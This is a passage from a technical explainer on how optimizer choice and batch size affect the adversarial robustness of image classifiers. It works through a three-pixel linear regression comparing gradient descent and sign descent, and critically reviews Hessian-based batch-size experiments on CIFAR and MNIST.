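Their largest effect was for tuning each ensemble member's learning rate, momentum and weight decay separately, which was associated with a gain of 34.5 points over an ordinary ensemble on CIFAR-10. But the separately tuned members were also trained on disjoint shares of the data, while every member of the ordinary ensemble saw all of it, so the regression estimate for tuning includes any effect of the data split. On Fashion-MNIST, where robust accuracy was already around 94 percent, the corresponding gain was 0.26 points and not statistically significant.

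## A three-frequency regression solved by gradient descent and sign descent

The experiments on seven datasets ranked the optimizers consistently. To derive this ranking, Ma and colleagues replaced the network with a linear model on three-pixel inputs, whose training can be worked out by hand. The model keeps the feature they consider essential, a frequency that never occurs in the data, so its weight doesn't affect the loss.

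### The set-up

For a signal $x$ of three pixels, the DCT is $\tilde x = Cx$ with

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac{1}{\sqrt3} & \tfrac{1}{\sqrt3} & \tfrac{1}{\sqrt3} \\ \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} & 0 & -\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} \\ \tfrac{1}{\sqrt6} & -\tfrac{2}{\sqrt6} & \tfrac{1}{\sqrt6} \end{pmatrix}.$$

Frequency 0 measures overall brightness, frequency 1 the difference between the two outer pixels, and frequency 2 the contrast between the middle pixel and its neighbours. Ma and colleagues drew the amplitudes of frequencies 0 and 1 from independent normal distributions with mean zero and variances $\sigma_0^2$ and $\sigma_1^2$. They gave frequency 2 a variance of zero, so the middle pixel always equals the average of the outer two.

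The model predicts $\langle w, x\rangle$. Since $C$ is orthogonal, this equals $\langle \tilde w, \tilde x\rangle$ with $\tilde w = Cw$, so one can describe the same model by its pixel weights or its frequency weights. A fixed set of true weights $\tilde w^*$ produces the targets, $y = \langle \tilde w^*, \tilde x\rangle$, and the loss is half the squared error. Write $e_i = \tilde w_i - \tilde w_i^*$ for the error in each weight. The standard risk, meaning the expected loss on unaltered inputs, is

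$$R_s = \tfrac12\left(\sigma_0^2 e_0^2 + \sigma_1^2 e_1^2\right).$$

The weight $\tilde w_2$ does not appear in it, so any model with the right weights on frequencies 0 and 1 fits the data exactly, whatever the value of $\tilde w_2$. In pixels, adding any multiple of $(1, -2, 1)$ to the weights leaves every prediction on the data unchanged.

An attacker, however, can add a perturbation that breaks the averaging rule. Suppose the attacker may add any $\Delta$ with $\|\Delta\|_2 \le \epsilon$, a limit that has the same meaning in pixels and in frequencies. The prediction error becomes $\langle \tilde x, e\rangle + \langle \tilde\Delta, \tilde w\rangle$. At an exact solution the first term is zero for every input, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the second is at most $\epsilon\|\tilde w\|_2$, which the attacker reaches by pointing $\tilde\Delta$ along $\tilde w$. The adversarial risk, the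 expected loss under the worst such perturbation, is therefore

$$R_a = \tfrac12\,(\epsilon\,\|\tilde w\|_2)^2 .$$

The squared norm is the sum of the squares of the three frequency weights. All exact solutions have the same weights on frequencies 0 and 1 and differ only in the idle weight. The most robust solution has an idle weight of zero.

When the fit is not exact, the risk has two more terms. With $S^2 = \sigma_0^2e_0^2 + \sigma_1^2e_1^2$ it is

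$$R_a = \tfrac12 S^2 + \epsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;S\,\|\tilde w\|_2 + \tfrac{\epsilon^2}{2}\|\tilde w\|_2^2 .$$

(The published formula omits the square root that turns $S^2$ into $S$ in the middle term, a slip that disappears at an exact solution.)

### Gradient descent never moves the idle weight

Gradient descent (GD) is SGD with the exact gradient in place of a mini-batch estimate. Along frequency $i$ the gradient of $R_s$ is $\sigma_i^2 e_i$, so each step gives

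$$e_i(t+1) = (1 - \eta\sigma_i^2)\, e_i(t).$$

For frequencies 0 and 1 the factor is below 1, so the error shrinks to zero. For frequency 2 the factor is exactly 1, so the weight keeps its initial value, and GD ends at $(\tilde w_0^*, \tilde w_1^*, \tilde w_2(0))$. GD follows the same path whether it is applied to the pixel weights or the frequency weights, because an orthogonal change of coordinates doesn't affect it.

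### Why sign descent moves it

SignGD lacks that property, and training takes place in pixel weights. Define

$$A = \frac{\sigma_0^2 e_0}{\sqrt3}, \qquad B = \frac{\sigma_1^2 e_1}{\sqrt2}.$$

The gradient with respect to the three pixel weights is then $(A+B,\; A,\; A-B)$. Its component along the idle direction $(1,-2,1)$ is proportional to $(A+B) - 2A + (A-B) = 0$, so GD does not change the idle weight. SignGD keeps only the signs of the three entries. If $A$ and $B$ are both negative and $|B| > |A|$, the signs are $(-,-,+)$ and the same sum becomes $-1 + 2 + 1 = 2$. The SignGD step therefore moves the weights along the idle direction, along which the data have no component.

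If the frequency weights were trained directly, the gradient on frequency 2 would be zero, and signGD would leave that unused weight unchanged. The damage occurs because signGD takes signs in one set of coordinates while the data have their structure in another. The same is true of photographs, because their low-energy directions are mixtures of many pixels.

Ma and colleagues listed all 27 combinations of signs for $A$, $A+B$ and $A-B$, of which 13 can occur. Apart from ties and exact zeros, which a random start almost never produces, they reduce to two kinds of step:

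| | Change in $\tilde w_0$ | Change in $\tilde w_1$ | Change in $\tilde w_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lvert A\rvert > \lvert B\rvert$ | $\sqrt3\,\eta$ | 0 | 0 |
| $\lvert A\rvert < \lvert B\rvert$ | $\eta/\sqrt3$ | $\sqrt2\,\eta$ | $\sqrt{2/3}\,\eta$ |

Each step moves $\tilde w_0$ and $\tilde w_1$ toward their targets, overshooting only when they are within a step of them. The idle weight always moves opposite to $\tilde w_0$, so it falls steadily while $\tilde w_0$ rises toward its target. Once $\tilde w_0$ starts to oscillate around the target, the idle weight oscillates too and stops drifting, but it does not return to where it started.

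### The worked example

Ma and colleagues chose variances $(0.01, 0.0025, 0)$, true weights $(5, 10, 0)$, starting weights $(0.01, -0.01, 0.02)$ and a learning rate of 0.01. The starting errors are $e_0 = -4.99$ and $e_1 = -10.01$, so $A \approx -0.0288$ and $B \approx -0.0177$.

GD ends at $(5, 10, 0.02)$, whose squared norm is $25 + 100 + 0.0004$, or 125 for practical purposes.

SignGD begins with $|A| > |B|$. All three entries of the pixel gradient are negative, so every pixel weight rises by 0.01 per step and only frequency 0 learns. After 112 steps, $e_0$ has shrunk to about $-3.05$ and $|A|$ has dropped below $|B|$. From then on, each step raises two pixel weights and lowers the third. Per step, $\tilde w_0$ gains 0.0058, $\tilde w_1$ gains 0.0141, and the idle weight $\tilde w_2$ loses 0.0082. $|A|$ shrinks faster than $|B|$, so this pattern holds until $\tilde w_0$ reaches its target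 some 530 steps later, when $\tilde w_2$ is about $-4.30$. Over the remaining 180 or so steps, frequency 1 finishes learning while $\tilde w_0$ and $\tilde w_2$ oscillate with no net change.

SignGD's final weights are about $(5.0, 10.0, -4.3)$, with a squared norm of about 143. Ma and colleagues measured a ratio of 1.146 between the adversarial risks of signGD and GD. Multiplying this ratio by GD's squared norm of 125 gives about 143.3. The first two weights contribute 125 of that, so the third has a size of about $\sqrt{18.3} \approx 4.3$. The measurement therefore agrees with the hand calculation, even though the experiment estimated each gradient from 1,000 sampled inputs. SignGD's fit is not quite exact, but its standard risk is only about one millionth, and at the paper's attack size of $\epsilon = \sqrt2$ the inexact fit adds about 0.02 to an adversarial risk of 143.

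SignGD took about 820 steps. At the same learning rate, GD takes about 276,000 steps to bring $\tilde w_1$ within 0.01 of its target, because each step multiplies the error in that weight by $1 - 0.000025$. Rescaling the gradient saves a lot of time here, and the idle weight is a by-product of the rescaling.

A general formula follows from the table of steps. While $|A| < |B|$, the idle weight moves $\sqrt2$ times as far as $\tilde w_0$. That phase starts when $|A| = |B|$, which happens at $|e_0| = \sqrt{3/2}\,(\sigma_1^2/\sigma_0^2)\,|e_1(0)|$, so

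$$|\Delta\tilde w_2| \approx \sqrt3\;\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_0^2}\;|\tilde w_1^*| = \sqrt3 \times 0.25 \times 10 \approx 4.33 .$$

The paper's own expression has a range where this one has a single value:

$$|\Delta\tilde w_2| \approx \frac{3\sqrt2}{2}\,\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_0^2}\;c\;|\tilde w_1^*|, \qquad \frac{\sqrt6}{6} \le c \le \frac{\sqrt6}{3}.$$

It gives a drift between 2.17 and 4.33 and a risk ratio between $1 + 4.69/125 \approx 1.04$ and $1 + 18.75/125 = 1.15$. Only the upper end is realistic, since the lower one would need a tie between $|A|$ and $|B|$ at every step. (The ratio printed in the paper's main text has $\tilde w_0^{*2}$ in its numerator for this case, which would give 1.01 to 1.04. The appendix has $\tilde w_1^{*2}$, and that version reproduces the interval the paper reports.)

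The formula no longer contains the learning rate $\eta$. A smaller $\eta$ makes each step shorter but proportionally increases the number of steps, so the idle weight drifts just as far.

### How far the example reaches

Ma and colleagues conclude that the GD solution is always more robust against $\ell_2$ perturbations than the signGD solution, but this depends on starting weights close to zero. If the idle weight had started at 4 instead of 0.02, GD would have left it there, for a squared norm of 141. SignGD would have lowered it by 4.33 to about $-0.33$, for a squared norm of about 125. With these targets, signGD gives the more robust model whenever the idle weight starts above roughly 2.2. GD is typically more robust because usual initializations are near zero. Ma and colleagues acknowledge part of this when they note that GD has no mechanism for removing idle weights. If the weights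 on $k$ idle frequencies each start with variance $s^2$, they permanently add $ks^2$ to GD's expected squared norm.

The effect is also modest. A 15 percent increase in squared norm raises the largest output change that an attack of a given size can cause by 7 percent. If training starts near zero and $\sigma_1^2$ is below a third of $\sigma_0^2$, as the paper assumes, the same algebra shows that the risk ratio is at most $9/7$, about 1.29, for any targets. This is far smaller than the collapse in accuracy that separated some of the networks. Larger inputs have many idle directions and might accumulate a larger effect, but the analysis covers only three dimensions because the sign patterns become unmanageable beyond that.

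The result also depends on frequency 2 having zero variance. If its variance were tiny but positive, the problem would have a single solution. GD would approach it slowly, and signGD would also converge to it if its learning rate decayed to zero, so the optimizers would differ only because training was unfinished. Real images are closer to this case, since their high frequencies are faint but present.

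Ma and colleagues also ran Adam on the same problem from the same starting point. Its errors on frequencies 0 and 1 closely followed signGD's, and its idle weight also grew until $\tilde w_0$ began to oscillate. Adam and RMSProp both ended with a higher adversarial risk than GD.

### Adding weight decay

An L2 penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ gives GD the mechanism that it lacks. The idle weight now obeys

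$$\tilde w_2(t+1) = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\tilde w_2(t)$$

and shrinks to zero. The useful weights pay for it, because they settle at $\tfrac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_i^2 + \lambda}\,\tilde w_i^*$ instead of at their targets. With $\lambda = 0.0001$ in the worked example they end at 4.95 and 9.62. The squared norm falls from 125 to 117, and the standard risk rises from zero to about 0.0002.

At $\eta = 0.01$, the idle weight halves about every 690,000 steps, while the error on frequency 1 shrinks by a factor of $e$ every 38,000. A run that stops when the training loss levels off would leave most of a large idle weight in place. Ma and colleagues point out that starting from zero also avoids a large idle weight, without worsening the fit.

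For signGD, the effect of weight decay depends on whether it is applied before or after the optimizer takes the sign of the gradient. If it is applied before, the penalized loss has a single minimum, where the idle weight is zero, and the signs begin to respond to the idle weight once the errors on the other frequencies are small. But those errors keep fluctuating because the steps have constant length, and the fluctuations can outweigh a weak penalty. A smaller learning rate helps with this, although it did not prevent the drift.

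Decoupled decay, as in AdamW, shrinks every weight separately from the sign step. It pulls the idle weight toward zero but also pulls the useful weights below their targets, and the sign steps that restore them can push the idle weight away from zero again. Decoupled decay does limit the largest weight. A sign step adds at most $\eta$ and the decay removes $\eta\lambda|w_i|$, so no weight can grow past $1/\lambda$. Xie and Li proved in 2024 that if AdamW's weights converge, they satisfy the first-order conditions for minimizing the loss under a bound on the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest absolute weight. In the worked example the bound would be 10,000, far above any weight that occurs, so it does not select among the exact solutions.

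### Changing the attacker's norm

Everything so far concerned $\ell_2$ attacks. For other attacks the Euclidean norm of the weights is the wrong quantity. The dual of a norm $\|\cdot\|$ is

$$\|w\|_* = \max_{\|\Delta\| \le 1} |\langle w, \Delta\rangle| ,$$

so a perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can change a linear model's output by up to $\epsilon\|w\|_*$ and no more. The $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual. The dual of $\ell_\infty$ is $\ell_1$, the sum of the absolute weights, which is the quantity that FGSM exploits. The dual of $\ell_1$ is $\ell_\infty$: an attacker with a fixed total budget spends all of it on the pixel with the largest weight.

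Applying this to the worked example requires the pixel weights, which are about $(9.97, 2.87, -4.18)$ for GD's solution and $(8.2, 6.4, -5.9)$ for signGD's. The entries below are the largest change in output per unit of perturbation, and the last column gives the lowest value any exact solution achieves.

| Attack | Relevant weight norm | GD | SignGD | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | $\ell_2$ | 11.2 | 12.0 | 11.2 |
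| $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_1$ | 17.0 | 20.5 | 14.1 |
| $\ell_1$ | $\ell_\infty$ | 10.0 | 8.2 | 7.6 |

GD is more robust than signGD against $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks but less robust against $\ell_1$ attacks. The idle weight, which Ma and colleagues treat as purely harmful, makes the output depend more evenly on the pixels, which helps against an attacker who concentrates on one of them. For Gaussian noise the relevant norm is again $\ell_2$, because noise with standard deviation $s$ in each pixel changes the output by a random amount with standard deviation $s\|w\|_2$.

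The linear example thus favours GD under all three kinds of perturbation used in the seven-dataset experiments, which agrees with the networks' ranking. An $\ell_1$ attack would have been a sharper test of the theory, since the adaptive optimizer should do better in that case.

### Classification, where the starting point washes out

Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, turned this duality into a general statement about linear classifiers. Let the labels be $y_i = \pm1$ and suppose that some linear classifier gets every training point right. A perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can lower the score $y_i\langle w, x_i\rangle$ by at most $\epsilon\|w\|_*$, so every training point withstands attacks up to

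$$\epsilon_{\max} = \min_i \frac{y_i\langle w, x_i\rangle}{\|w\|_*} .$$

This is the classifier's margin measured in the dual norm. The maximally robust classifier has the largest margin, a result from the older field of robust optimization.

They combined it with a theorem by Suriya Gunasekar and colleagues about steepest descent, which takes the best step of a given length under a chosen norm. GD uses the $\ell_2$ norm and signGD the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient, uses the $\ell_1$ norm. On separable data with the exponential loss, each method converges in direction to the classifier with the largest margin in its own norm. GD therefore ends with the best possible robustness to $\ell_2$ attacks, signGD to $\ell_1$ attacks, and coordinate descent to $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Neither GD nor signGD, the two optimizers in the three-frequency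 example, is the best choice against the $\ell_\infty$ attacks that most robustness studies use.

The theorem holds for any starting weights, unlike the regression result. In separable classification the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so training never settles on final weights. Under GD an idle weight stays at its initial value while the useful weights grow without limit, so its share of the total shrinks. Under signGD an idle component can grow along with the rest. Faghri and colleagues observe that the bias in linear regression is harder to characterize because it depends on the initialization.

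Experiments on synthetic separable data with more dimensions than training points confirmed that one optimizer reaches maximum robustness for each attack norm, and that the gaps between optimizers widen as the number of dimensions per training point grows. The experiments measured robustness at the training points, so the result doesn't cover accuracy on new data.

Explicit regularization and architecture also affect robustness. A vanishingly small penalty selects the classifier with the largest margin in the penalty's norm, so small $\ell_2$ regularization should lead every optimizer to the same $\ell_2$-robust classifier if training runs long enough to minimize the penalized loss. Architecture can change which perturbations a model resists best even when the optimizer stays the same. When GD trains a two-layer linear network whose first layer is a convolution, it ends at the classifier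 most robust to perturbations with bounded Fourier coefficients, even though the network can compute only linear functions.

### From sign descent to Adam

These theorems cover signGD, but people train with Adam. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) proves that in linear classification on separable data, full-batch Adam with a learning rate that decays to zero reaches the largest $\ell_\infty$ margin, like signGD. With learning rates proportional to $t^{-a}$ for $a$ below 1, the distance to that margin shrinks polynomially in the number of steps, while GD converges more slowly.

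Their result depends on setting Adam's stability constant $\delta$ to zero. Earlier work by Bohan Wang and colleagues kept $\delta$ positive and found that Adam converges to the largest $\ell_2$ margin, as GD does. The gradients of a separable problem shrink toward zero, so any fixed positive $\delta$ eventually dominates the denominator and Adam effectively stops rescaling the gradients. Both results are correct, but they describe different stages of training. Zhang and colleagues argue that their result better describes training in practice, because with the default $\delta = 10^{-8}$ training seldom lasts until the gradients are that small.

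Batch size can also change the outcome. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) shows that Adam can converge to the classifier with the largest $\ell_2$ margin when trained on one example at a time. Signum (signGD with momentum) keeps its $\ell_\infty$ bias at every batch size. By this theory, a small-batch Adam model could be as robust to $\ell_2$ attacks as an SGD model, and we could not tell this from the signGD analysis.

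The most serious difficulty concerns depth. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, studied networks whose output scales as the $L$-th power of their parameters, which includes linear and ReLU networks of $L$ layers without bias terms. They let the learning rate vary as $t^\alpha$. For schedules with

$$\alpha < \frac1L - 1$$

They showed in earlier work that Adam has an $\ell_\infty$ bias. For an $L$-layer network whose learning rate scales as $t^\alpha$, they proved the same bias for $\alpha$ between $\tfrac1L - 1$ and $\tfrac1L - \tfrac12$, under an extra condition on the gradients. The bias disappears when $\alpha$ is above $\tfrac1L - \tfrac12$. That range includes a constant learning rate for any network with three or more layers and, with ten layers, every schedule that decays more slowly than $t^{-0.4}$.

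In that range they proved for deep linear networks that no fixed convex function of the parameters, and hence no squared norm, describes which solution Adam prefers. The solution depends on $v_t$, Adam's running average of squared gradients. The loss falls roughly as $\beta_2^{t/2}$, which for $\beta_2 = 0.999$ means by a factor of $e$ about every 2,000 steps. The squared gradients therefore shrink about as fast as their contributions to $v_t$ decay, and the relative sizes of $v_t$'s entries converge to values that depend on the whole course of training. Once these proportions settle, Adam behaves like GD with a fixed scale for each weight, and it maximizes a weighted $\ell_2$ margin whose weights depend on the run. Two runs on the same data can therefore reach different solutions because they started from different initializations.

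These results assume $\delta = 0$ and full-batch training that continues indefinitely. Their norms also apply to a network's parameters, which are the weights on the pixels only in a single-layer model, so duality alone does not convert a parameter margin into robustness to input perturbations. Even so, Gronich and Vardi show that Adam can differ from signGD late in training in a deep network. Ma and colleagues saw the two match closely, but in a one-layer model and during the few hundred steps when it was still fitting the data.

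## Large batches, loss curvature and adversarial accuracy on CIFAR

Batch size may affect robustness as much as the choice of optimizer does. In *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018) trained the same small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with different batch sizes. Test accuracy was 77.68 percent with batches of 16 and 77.31 percent with batches of 2,048. Under an attack that could shift every pixel by 0.02, accuracy fell to 30.38 percent for the small-batch network and 3.77 percent for the large-batch one. They linked this difference to sharpness, following an earlier claim that large batches lead training into sharp minima.

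### The claim that large batches find sharp minima

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, wanted to explain why networks trained with large batches often have lower clean test accuracy. They trained six networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a speech dataset, using Adam with batches of either 256 examples or a tenth of the training set. They ran each configuration five times, training until the loss stopped improving. All six networks had higher test accuracy when trained with small batches, by 0.2 points on MNIST and about 2 to 5 points on the other datasets.

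Hessian eigenvalues were too expensive for them to compute, so they measured sharpness by searching a small box around the final weights $w$ for the highest training loss $f$:

$$\phi = 100 \times \frac{\max_{z} f(w+z) - f(w)}{1 + f(w)}, \qquad |z_i| \le \epsilon\,(|w_i| + 1).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the deeper CIFAR-10 network had a sharpness score of 8.68 after small-batch training and 925.32 after large-batch training. The search for the highest nearby loss took only ten steps, so it may have missed the true maximum. The loss rose steeply along only about 5 percent of directions and was fairly flat along the rest.

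Keskar and colleagues attributed the difference between small-batch and large-batch training to gradient noise. In their account, the noise in small-batch steps pushes the weights out of narrow valleys in the loss, so the run settles only in a wide one. A large-batch run has less noise and stays in whichever valley it enters first. They showed that sharpness and lower test accuracy occur together, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. They didn't test adversarial robustness.

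### How Yao and colleagues measured curvature

Yao and colleagues computed the eigenvalues directly. The Hessian $H$ of a network with a million weights has $10^{12}$ entries, too many to store, but the product of $H$ with a vector $v$ costs little more than an ordinary gradient:

$$Hv = \nabla_w\big(\nabla_w L(w)^\top v\big).$$

Power iteration starts from a random $v$, replaces it with $Hv$, rescales it to length 1 and repeats. Multiplying by $H$ scales the part of $v$ along each eigenvector by its eigenvalue, so the direction whose eigenvalue is largest in magnitude soon dominates. Yao and colleagues found the top 20 eigenvalues this way, iterating until the relative error fell to $10^{-4}$.

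They trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 (C1 and C2), an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100 and a LeNet-style network on MNIST. Every run continued until the training loss reached 0.001 or less, without weight decay or dropout. This stopping rule is better than a fixed number of epochs, which could leave the large-batch runs undertrained. They repeated the experiments at least three times and found consistent results, although their tables don't give the spread. They measured robustness with FGSM, a one-step attack, limiting the change to each pixel to 0.01 or 0.02.

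### Accuracy under attack by batch size

The table shows their results for C1 on CIFAR-10. The accuracies are for test images, and the eigenvalues are for the training loss, first with respect to the weights and then the input image.

| Batch size | Clean accuracy (%) | Top eigenvalue, weights | Top eigenvalue, input | Accuracy at 0.01 (%) | Accuracy at 0.02 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 77.68 | 0.64 | 2.69 | 42.70 | 30.38 |
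| 32 | 76.77 | 0.97 | 3.43 | 43.30 | 31.23 |
| 64 | 77.32 | 0.77 | 3.14 | 44.76 | 32.59 |
| 128 | 78.84 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 39.09 | 25.20 |
| 256 | 78.54 | 3.34 | 1.51 | 34.94 | 19.99 |
| 512 | 79.25 | 16.88 | 1.97 | 25.08 | 12.94 |
| 1,024 | 78.50 | 51.67 | 3.11 | 21.57 | 8.40 |
| 2,048 | 77.31 | 80.18 | 5.18 | 16.31 | 3.77 |

Clean accuracy stays between 76.8 and 79.3 percent and peaks at a batch size of 512, so the less robust networks aren't simply worse classifiers. The networks trained with batch sizes of 64 and 2,048 differ by 0.01 points in clean accuracy but by 29 points in adversarial accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.02. The top eigenvalue of the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights is about a hundred times larger at batch size 2,048.

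From a batch size of 128 onward, each increase raises the eigenvalue and lowers accuracy under attack. Between 16 and 64, robust accuracy rises slightly, while the eigenvalue rises and then falls.

C2 showed the same trend over a narrower range. From batch 256 to 2,048, its clean accuracy stayed around 79 to 80 percent, while the top eigenvalue rose from 0.62 to 4.30 and accuracy under an attack of 0.02 fell from 38 to 16 percent. On MNIST, from batch 64 to 2,048, the eigenvalue rose from 0.49 to 44.30 and accuracy under an attack of 0.2 fell from 53 to 19 percent.

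The CIFAR-100 results are less informative than they look:

| Batch size | Clean accuracy (%) | Top eigenvalue, weights | Accuracy at 0.01 (%) | Accuracy at 0.02 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 70.81 | 0.022 | 39.94 | 34.48 |
| 128 | 70.90 | 0.055 | 38.77 | 33.73 |
| 256 | 68.60 | 1.090 | 35.02 | 28.37 |
| 512 | 68.60 | 1.090 | 35.02 | 28.37 |

The last two rows are identical, and the top eigenvalue of the test loss is also the same in both, at 148.29. Only the accuracies on attacked training images differ, by about half a point or less. Two separately trained networks would almost never agree on all these figures, so a copying error or a single network evaluated twice seems the most likely explanation. Yao and colleagues printed the same rows in the NeurIPS conference version. The table therefore supports a comparison of three batch sizes at most. Clean accuracy also drops by 2.3 points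 between batch sizes 128 and 256, which could account for some of the 5.4-point drop in adversarial accuracy at 0.02.

### Curvature with respect to the input

Large batches do not make the loss curve more sharply in every sense, because the input eigenvalues do not rise consistently with batch size. In C1, they fall from 3.43 at batch 32 to 1.41 at batch 128, then climb to 5.18. In C2, the input eigenvalue on training data drops from 12.10 to 0.145 as the batch grows from 256 to 2,048, while robustness declines.

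Yao and colleagues found that the C1 network trained with batches of 512 has a smaller input gradient and smaller input curvature than the one trained with batches of 32. However, its accuracy under adversarial perturbations of size 0.02 is 12.94 percent, compared with 31.23 percent for the small-batch network. They concluded that neither measure tracks adversarial accuracy, and suggested that large batches may produce less stable decision boundaries.

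Their measures may be unsuitable. On a training image that the network classifies with near certainty, the loss is almost zero and almost flat, even if the image lies close to a decision boundary. The mean gradient is hundreds of times larger on test images than on training images, probably because the network misclassifies about 22 percent of the test images, which an attacker has no reason to change. As with the Lipschitz bound, a fairer measure would also account for the gap between the top two scores and use only correctly classified images.

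Curvature in the weights has no necessary connection with robustness, as Yao and colleagues point out. For a one-weight model with loss $(\theta x - y)^2$, the second derivative with respect to the weight is $2x^2$, which depends only on the data, while the second derivative with respect to the input is $2\theta^2$, which depends only on the weight. Similarly, in the three-frequency regression, GD and signGD reached solutions with identical weight curvature but different adversarial risks. So the association between weight curvature and robustness in the tables needs an explanation specific to deep networks.

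The stopping rule adds a complication. For a confident correct prediction, the cross-entropy loss and its curvature shrink together. If one score leads the other by $m$ in a two-class problem, the loss is about $e^{-m}$, and so is its second derivative with respect to $m$. Suppose one run stops at a loss of 0.001 and another at 0.0001. The second could have about a tenth of the curvature even if the two networks were otherwise alike. Yao and colleagues required "0.001 or better" but didn't report the final losses, so some of the hundredfold range in eigenvalues may reflect how far each run continued. (Rescaling the weights can also change sharpness without changing any prediction, though they argue that this isn't a concern when the network stays the same and only hyperparameters change.)

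They offered adversarial training as further evidence. After an ordinary 100-epoch run, they trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks on adversarial images for another five or ten epochs, and the curvature fell. But the learning rate had halved every five epochs, from 0.01 to about $2 \times 10^{-8}$, and they reset it to 0.01 for the extra epochs. That increase, by a factor of about half a million, could reduce curvature by itself. They report no run with extra epochs on clean images at the same rate, which would have tested this. Keskar and colleagues had also tried adversarial training, as a remedy for large batches, but the minima remained relatively sharp.

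### What else changed with the batch size

The number of steps also differed, from 3,125 per epoch at a batch size of 16 to about 24 at 2,048, and training to the same loss doesn't equalize it. Yao and colleagues don't state the learning rate for their batch-size experiments, but they say that conditions were the same for all batch sizes, which suggests a single rate.

A single rate can favour sharp minima at large batch sizes. On a quadratic loss with curvature $h$, gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1 - \eta h$ at each step, so it can settle only if

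$$h < \frac{2}{\eta}.$$

At $\eta = 0.01$, the rate Yao and colleagues used elsewhere in the paper, the stability limit $2/\eta$ is 200, and every training eigenvalue in their tables is below it. If the rate grew in proportion to the batch size, starting from 0.01 at a batch size of 64, it would be 0.32 at 2,048 and the limit would be 6.25. A minimum with a curvature of 80 would then be unstable, even with momentum of 0.9, which raises both limits by a factor of 1.9. Real losses aren't quadratic and curvature changes during training, but the calculation shows how too small a learning rate could produce the sharpness that they attribute to batch size.

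They did try scaling the learning rate, but only for clean accuracy and at much larger batch sizes. At a batch size of 8,000, accuracy was 75.2 percent with scaling and 75.59 percent without it. At 10,000, 25,000 and 50,000, the scaled runs had 10 percent accuracy, the same as random guessing among ten classes. Those runs evidently failed to train, so they can't be used to judge robustness.

Batch normalization is another possible cause, because it depends on the mini-batch and both C1 and C2 use it. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because the MNIST network doesn't use it and also became less robust as batch size grew. *Reducing Adversarial Vulnerability through Adaptive Training Batch Size* replaced batch normalization with a special initialization and still found that smaller batches improved robustness, although going from 128 to 8 made training take up to ten times as long.

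Yao and colleagues trained every model without weight decay, so their experiments don't show whether an ordinary amount would flatten the large-batch minima or narrow the gap in robustness.

The attack was weak, and the paper includes only a partial check of this. It reports that a ten-step version of FGSM made no difference in the batch-size experiments, but the extra steps made a large difference elsewhere in the paper. On another CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 15.25 percent under the one-step attack and 4.46 percent under the ten-step attack. On MNIST the ten-step attack was the weaker one, leaving 77.27 percent accuracy compared with 60.37 percent for one step, probably because its settings were poorly chosen.

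A stronger attack can only lower these accuracies, so the large-batch result of 3.77 percent can't be far above the true value, but the small-batch result of 30.38 percent could be. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers on several measures besides accuracy, reports that AutoAttack leaves nearly all models trained without adversarial examples below 10 percent accuracy. In two of its training set-ups, an FGSM and PGD test showed better robustness where AutoAttack showed no change, though the differences weren't statistically significant. AutoAttack could also shrink the gap between small and large batches.

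### Scaling the learning rate

By 2018, researchers had ways to recover the clean accuracy lost with large batches. Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, used the linear scaling rule, which multiplies the learning rate by $k$ whenever the batch size is multiplied by $k$. Suppose that $k$ small-batch steps start from weights $w_t$. Together they move the weights by

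$$-\eta \sum_{j<k} g_j(w_{t+j}),$$

where $g_j$ is the gradient on the $j$-th small batch. One step on the combined batch with learning rate $\hat\eta$ moves them by

$$-\frac{\hat\eta}{k} \sum_{j<k} g_j(w_t).$$

If the gradients change little over those $k$ steps, the two movements match when $\hat\eta = k\eta$. This assumption fails early in training, when the weights change quickly, so Goyal and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first five epochs. They also computed batch-normalization statistics over groups of 32 images, because changing the group size would change the loss that the network minimizes. With these adjustments, a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet was as accurate at all batch sizes up to 8,192 as it was at 256. Above 8,192, accuracy fell quickly. They concluded that the main problem with large batches is that they make optimization harder.

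Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, preferred a square-root rule. The random part of an SGD step has a covariance proportional to $\eta^2/B$, so a learning rate proportional to $\sqrt{B}$ keeps the noise in each step constant. The linear rule instead keeps the noise per epoch constant. An epoch has $N/B$ steps for $N$ examples, so its accumulated noise is proportional to

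$$\frac{N}{B} \cdot \frac{\eta^2}{B} = N\left(\frac{\eta}{B}\right)^2,$$

which depends on the learning rate and batch size only through their ratio. The square-root rule thus makes sense if the large-batch run takes as many steps as the small-batch run, and the linear rule if it runs for as many epochs.

Hoffer and colleagues trained a 44-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and got 92.83 percent accuracy at a batch size of 128 but 86.10 percent at 4,096. Raising the learning rate brought the large-batch figure to 89.30 percent, and computing batch-normalization statistics on groups of 128 brought it to 90.50. Training for 32 times as many epochs, which equalized the number of steps, brought it to 93.07. They concluded that the accuracy loss came from taking fewer steps, not from the batch size itself.

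Neither paper measured robustness. Their results undermine the claim that large batches inherently generalize badly, but a method that restores clean accuracy may not restore robust accuracy.

### Small and large batches at a constant ratio

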